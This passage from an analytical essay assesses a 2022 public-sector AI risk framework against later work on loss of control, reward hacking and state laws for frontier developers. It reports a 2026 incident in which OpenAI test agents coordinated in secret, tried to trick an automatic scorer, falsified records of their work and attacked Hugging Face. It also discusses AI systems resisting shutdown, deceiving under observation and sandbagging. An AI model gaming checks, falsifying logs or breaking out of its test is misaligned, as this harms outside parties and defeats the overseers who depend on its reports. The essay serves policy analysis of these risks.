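The framework's definition of technological risks begins with loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. As PromptRiskDB reproduces it, the definition is broad enough to include simple software that stops a payment before an official has read the file, and it does not describe the system as having goals.

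Slattery and colleagues found more than this in the paper. Their 2024 review cites it for the claims that misaligned systems, whose goals conflict with those of their designers or users, may resist being shut down, and that gaining money, energy or other resources helps a system achieve its objectives. They also cite it for the possibility that a system might behave well under observation while hiding what it plans to do later, and on systems that manipulate people into giving them resources or weapons.

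Each of these claims cites the paper alongside other documents. The reviewers cite seven documents for the claim about shutdown, five each for the claims about resources and hidden aims, and three for the claim about manipulation. When reviewers list seven sources after a sentence, one may discuss machines that disable their own off switch while another only warns that autonomous systems are hard to stop. The coders also left the paper's general definition of technological risks uncoded, so they probably assigned this subdomain based on a more specific passage. The citations are good evidence that the paper raises the subject of systems that oppose human control, but weak evidence that it explains power-seeking or deception. Neither topic appears in the definition or among the MIT examples for the six categories.

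The subjects for which Slattery and colleagues cite only the 2022 paper are closer to an administrator's work, such as automated censorship and immature regulation, which arises because AI develops faster than governments can legislate.

To support its definition, the paper cites Matthew Scherer's law article *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016). Scherer distinguished a local loss of control, in which the people legally responsible for a system can no longer control it, from a general loss, in which nobody can. The 2022 definition omits this distinction, though it could be useful to officials. If a contractor loses control of its software, the agency can still disconnect it from the network, but after a general loss nobody would be able to intervene.

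More recent definitions of loss of control tend to cover only severe cases. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) applies the term to systems that operate outside effective control when regaining it is very difficult or impossible. The payment software would not qualify, since an official can turn it off and restore the payments. Unlike the 2022 definition, the 2026 paper also lists behaviours that researchers can look for as warning signs, including self-preservation, deception and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability).

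### What is missing, and what the authors could have known

The framework's biggest omission is how misalignment arises in training. Developers train many systems by rewarding a result they can measure. If the measure is a poor substitute for what they want, the system may learn to score well without doing what they intended, which researchers call reward hacking. In 2016 OpenAI described an agent that scored more points in a boat-racing game by circling and hitting the same targets than by finishing the race. A related problem is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it in other situations. For example, an agent trained on game levels with a coin always at the end learned to run to the end, and kept doing so after researchers moved the coin.

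Slattery and colleagues cite six documents on problems such as reward hacking, and the 2022 paper is not among them. The framework's nearest entries are programming errors and poor data, but reward hacking can occur even when the code has no errors and the data are accurate. Suppose a benefits office rewards an AI agent for closing cases. The agent might repeatedly ask claimants for documents they have already sent, until they give up and it can close their cases. An auditor who checked only for bugs and bias could easily approve the agent.

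The framework also has little on dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computers or the ability of a model to copy itself to other machines. It does cover cyberattacks and weapons, as the MIT coding shows, but someone worried about a criminal using AI for an attack will look for the criminal rather than test the model for dangerous capabilities. The MIT review's account of these capabilities relies heavily on Toby Shevlane and colleagues' *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023), which appeared a year after the framework.

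The framework only partly covers harm before deployment. Programming errors and biased data arise before anyone uses a system, which may be why the coders credited the paper with covering pre-deployment risks, but the harm they cause comes later, once the system is in public use. Damage done by a system while its developers are still testing it is a different problem, which the literature had barely considered. Fewer than 2% of the risks in the 2024 MIT database involved AI causing an intended outcome before deployment.

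Interactions among many AI agents were also an obscure subject. According to Burges Salmon's *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, the MIT team had no subdomain for them in 2024 and added one in a later update that brought the repository to 65 documents.

The framework doesn't rank risks by severity or likelihood, and later work often doesn't either. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) lists its categories alphabetically because their relative importance may vary with context and time. Rare disasters are also hard to rank because their probabilities are hard to estimate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a city's chatbot gives 500 wrong answers a year at a cost of €40 each, or €20,000 in total. The city also has an AI agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of destroying records worth €50 million. The agent's expected loss is €50,000 a year, so it deserves attention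 first. If the chance is really 1 in 10,000, the expected loss falls to €5,000 and the chatbot comes first. The city can't tell which probability is right, because it has never had such a loss. A framework could still mark which harms are irreversible without estimating probabilities.

Some of these omissions are excusable because the paper was out by May 2022, before Shevlane and colleagues published their work and before there were large groups of AI agents working on computers to learn from. But Norbert Wiener had warned in 1960 about machines whose purpose differs from what people really want, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, had explained reward hacking. The omission of training is therefore the hardest to excuse, though it is understandable, since someone who searches for work on governing AI in the public sector will rarely come across machine-learning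 experiments.

### Frameworks that start from catastrophe

Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, started with possible disasters and described four routes to them. People may use AI maliciously, for example to make a biological weapon. Competition may push companies or armies to deploy systems they don't trust. An organisation may cause an accident through poor safety practices. Finally, an AI system may escape control. For this last route, they explained how a system can exploit a flawed measure of success, how its goals can drift, and why it might seek power or deceive people. They also proposed safeguards for each route.

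The two frameworks overlap on competition, and the MIT review cites only these two works for the danger that states enter a military AI arms race. The 2023 paper is far more useful on systems that escape control, since a reader can follow the steps from a badly chosen reward to a disaster and look for places where someone could intervene. It achieves this by narrowing its scope. An official working only from its four routes to disaster might have missed the Dutch benefits scandal, which ruined families but did not threaten civilisation.

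The *International AI Safety Report*, written for governments by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers both ordinary and extreme harms. Its second edition, from February 2026, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It counts loss of control as a malfunction, along with unreliability, and reports that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is.

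The interim edition of 2024 described loss of control as a possible future in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain some AI agents, even once they are clearly doing harm. PromptRiskDB's *Loss of control* reproduces the passage, which attributes this to the limits of existing technical methods and the pressure to delegate decisions to AI. A benefits office can do nothing about the technical methods, but it faces strong pressure to delegate if it has a backlog of 4,000 claims and a system that could clear them by Friday. The framework could have included this pressure without discussing machine learning, and it would have suited its readers.

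### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. Each AI agent had to break into a prepared target and bring back a piece of data as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, and some had received impossible tasks by mistake.

About 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate through a shared message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The researchers concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so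 that they could trick it into passing them on impossible tasks. One agent assigned work to many others, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own work, because they wrongly assumed that the scorer would check those records for cheating. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. In a shorter post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

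The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded whether its safeguards were adequate, so they are a better source on what the agents did than on how the company let it happen.

An official who tried to file the incident under the six categories might arrive at something like this:

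| Part of the incident | Nearest category | What the category leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Agents went beyond the test they had been set | Technological (loss of control) | Why they did so |
| Agents divided up work and shared methods | None | Risks that arise only when agents act together |
| Agents attacked an outside company | Legal and regulatory (liability) | An attack that no person ordered |
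| Agents tried to falsify records | Technological (loss of control) | Audits that depend on those records |
| A prototype did harm during testing | Technological (loss of control) | Duties on a developer before release |

The legal category fits best, because Hugging Face had no part in the test and the framework's discussion of liability includes the question of who compensates victims. "Loss of control" is a reasonable label for much of the rest, but it covers three rows that need different responses. The guideline to monitor and audit systems is a good start, but an auditor who looked at one agent at a time might see only a request for help with a difficult exercise. The auditor would have to read the message board to see that hundreds of agents were working on an attack.

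People can also disagree about whether this was strictly a loss of control. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the agents escaped OpenAI's control. In Scherer's terms, that would be a local loss. Activity on the message board dropped sharply towards the end of 13 July, after many of the agents' runs had ended, so regaining control doesn't seem to have been nearly impossible. But Greenblatt notes that a compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which the investigators did not examine, continued after that date.

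The incident looks more like reward hacking than a pursuit of power for its own sake, since the agents were trying to get a passing score. Whether their training taught them to chase scores this way is a separate question. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already urged companies in July to log such incidents and investigate how the motives arose from training and deployment. The framework's six categories would not prompt an official to ask for such logs or investigations.

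### Later duties on developers

Three American states have gone well beyond the framework's general advice on closing legal gaps by imposing specific duties on companies that develop the most capable models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and protects whistleblowers.

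New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting period to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It applies to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. The audits begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

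Like the 2022 guidelines, these laws favour transparency, auditing and supervision, but they apply earlier in a model's life. Under SB 53, a large developer's safety framework must address catastrophic risks from models used only inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. The 2022 guidelines concern systems that an agency introduces and runs, so they contain nothing comparable for a prototype inside a laboratory.

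Even so, it is unclear whether the break-in would count as a critical safety incident in California. SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The OpenAI agents were taking a hacking test and trying to fool an automatic scorer, so a lawyer could argue either side.

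Requiring companies to publish a safety framework also doesn't ensure that the framework is good. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises the one from NAVER, a South Korean internet company, for treating loss of control as a single risk. The 2022 framework has the same fault. Auditors could press companies to be more precise, but they need something definite to check, such as whether a developer has tested its agents for attempts to alter their own logs.

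### Whether a guide for public agencies needs all this

A defender might say that the framework is right to cover only the risks an agency has the power to address. These laws do not require any town hall to publish a safety framework. Burnett-Davis uses the Speyer group's frameworks to advise local governments, whose staff could not have stopped an experiment inside OpenAI and could do very little with a chapter on goal misgeneralisation.

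This is a good argument for leaving laboratory methods out of a manual for offices that only use AI, but Wirtz, Weyerer and Kehl set themselves a wider task. They wrote about risks to "the public sector and society" and recommended an authority to supervise AI. Its staff would have to question developers, and they can't ask sensible questions about training unless they know what goes wrong in it. The framework therefore needs to prepare the part of government that will govern laboratories, though it doesn't have to govern them itself.

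Ordinary government offices can't completely ignore the risks of advanced AI either. They increasingly buy agents built on models that someone else trained, and any bad behavior a model learned in training can show up in the agent. An office doesn't need to understand the mathematics to ask its supplier whether the agent has ever cheated on a test, what it did, and whether the office can stop it without the supplier's help.

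Public bodies could also be in Hugging Face's position. A land registry that had never bought an AI system could still hold something that another organisation's agents were looking for. The guideline to keep people in control of AI systems would not help the registry, because the agents would belong to someone else. The registry would need good computer security and a way to contact someone at the developer who could switch the agents off.
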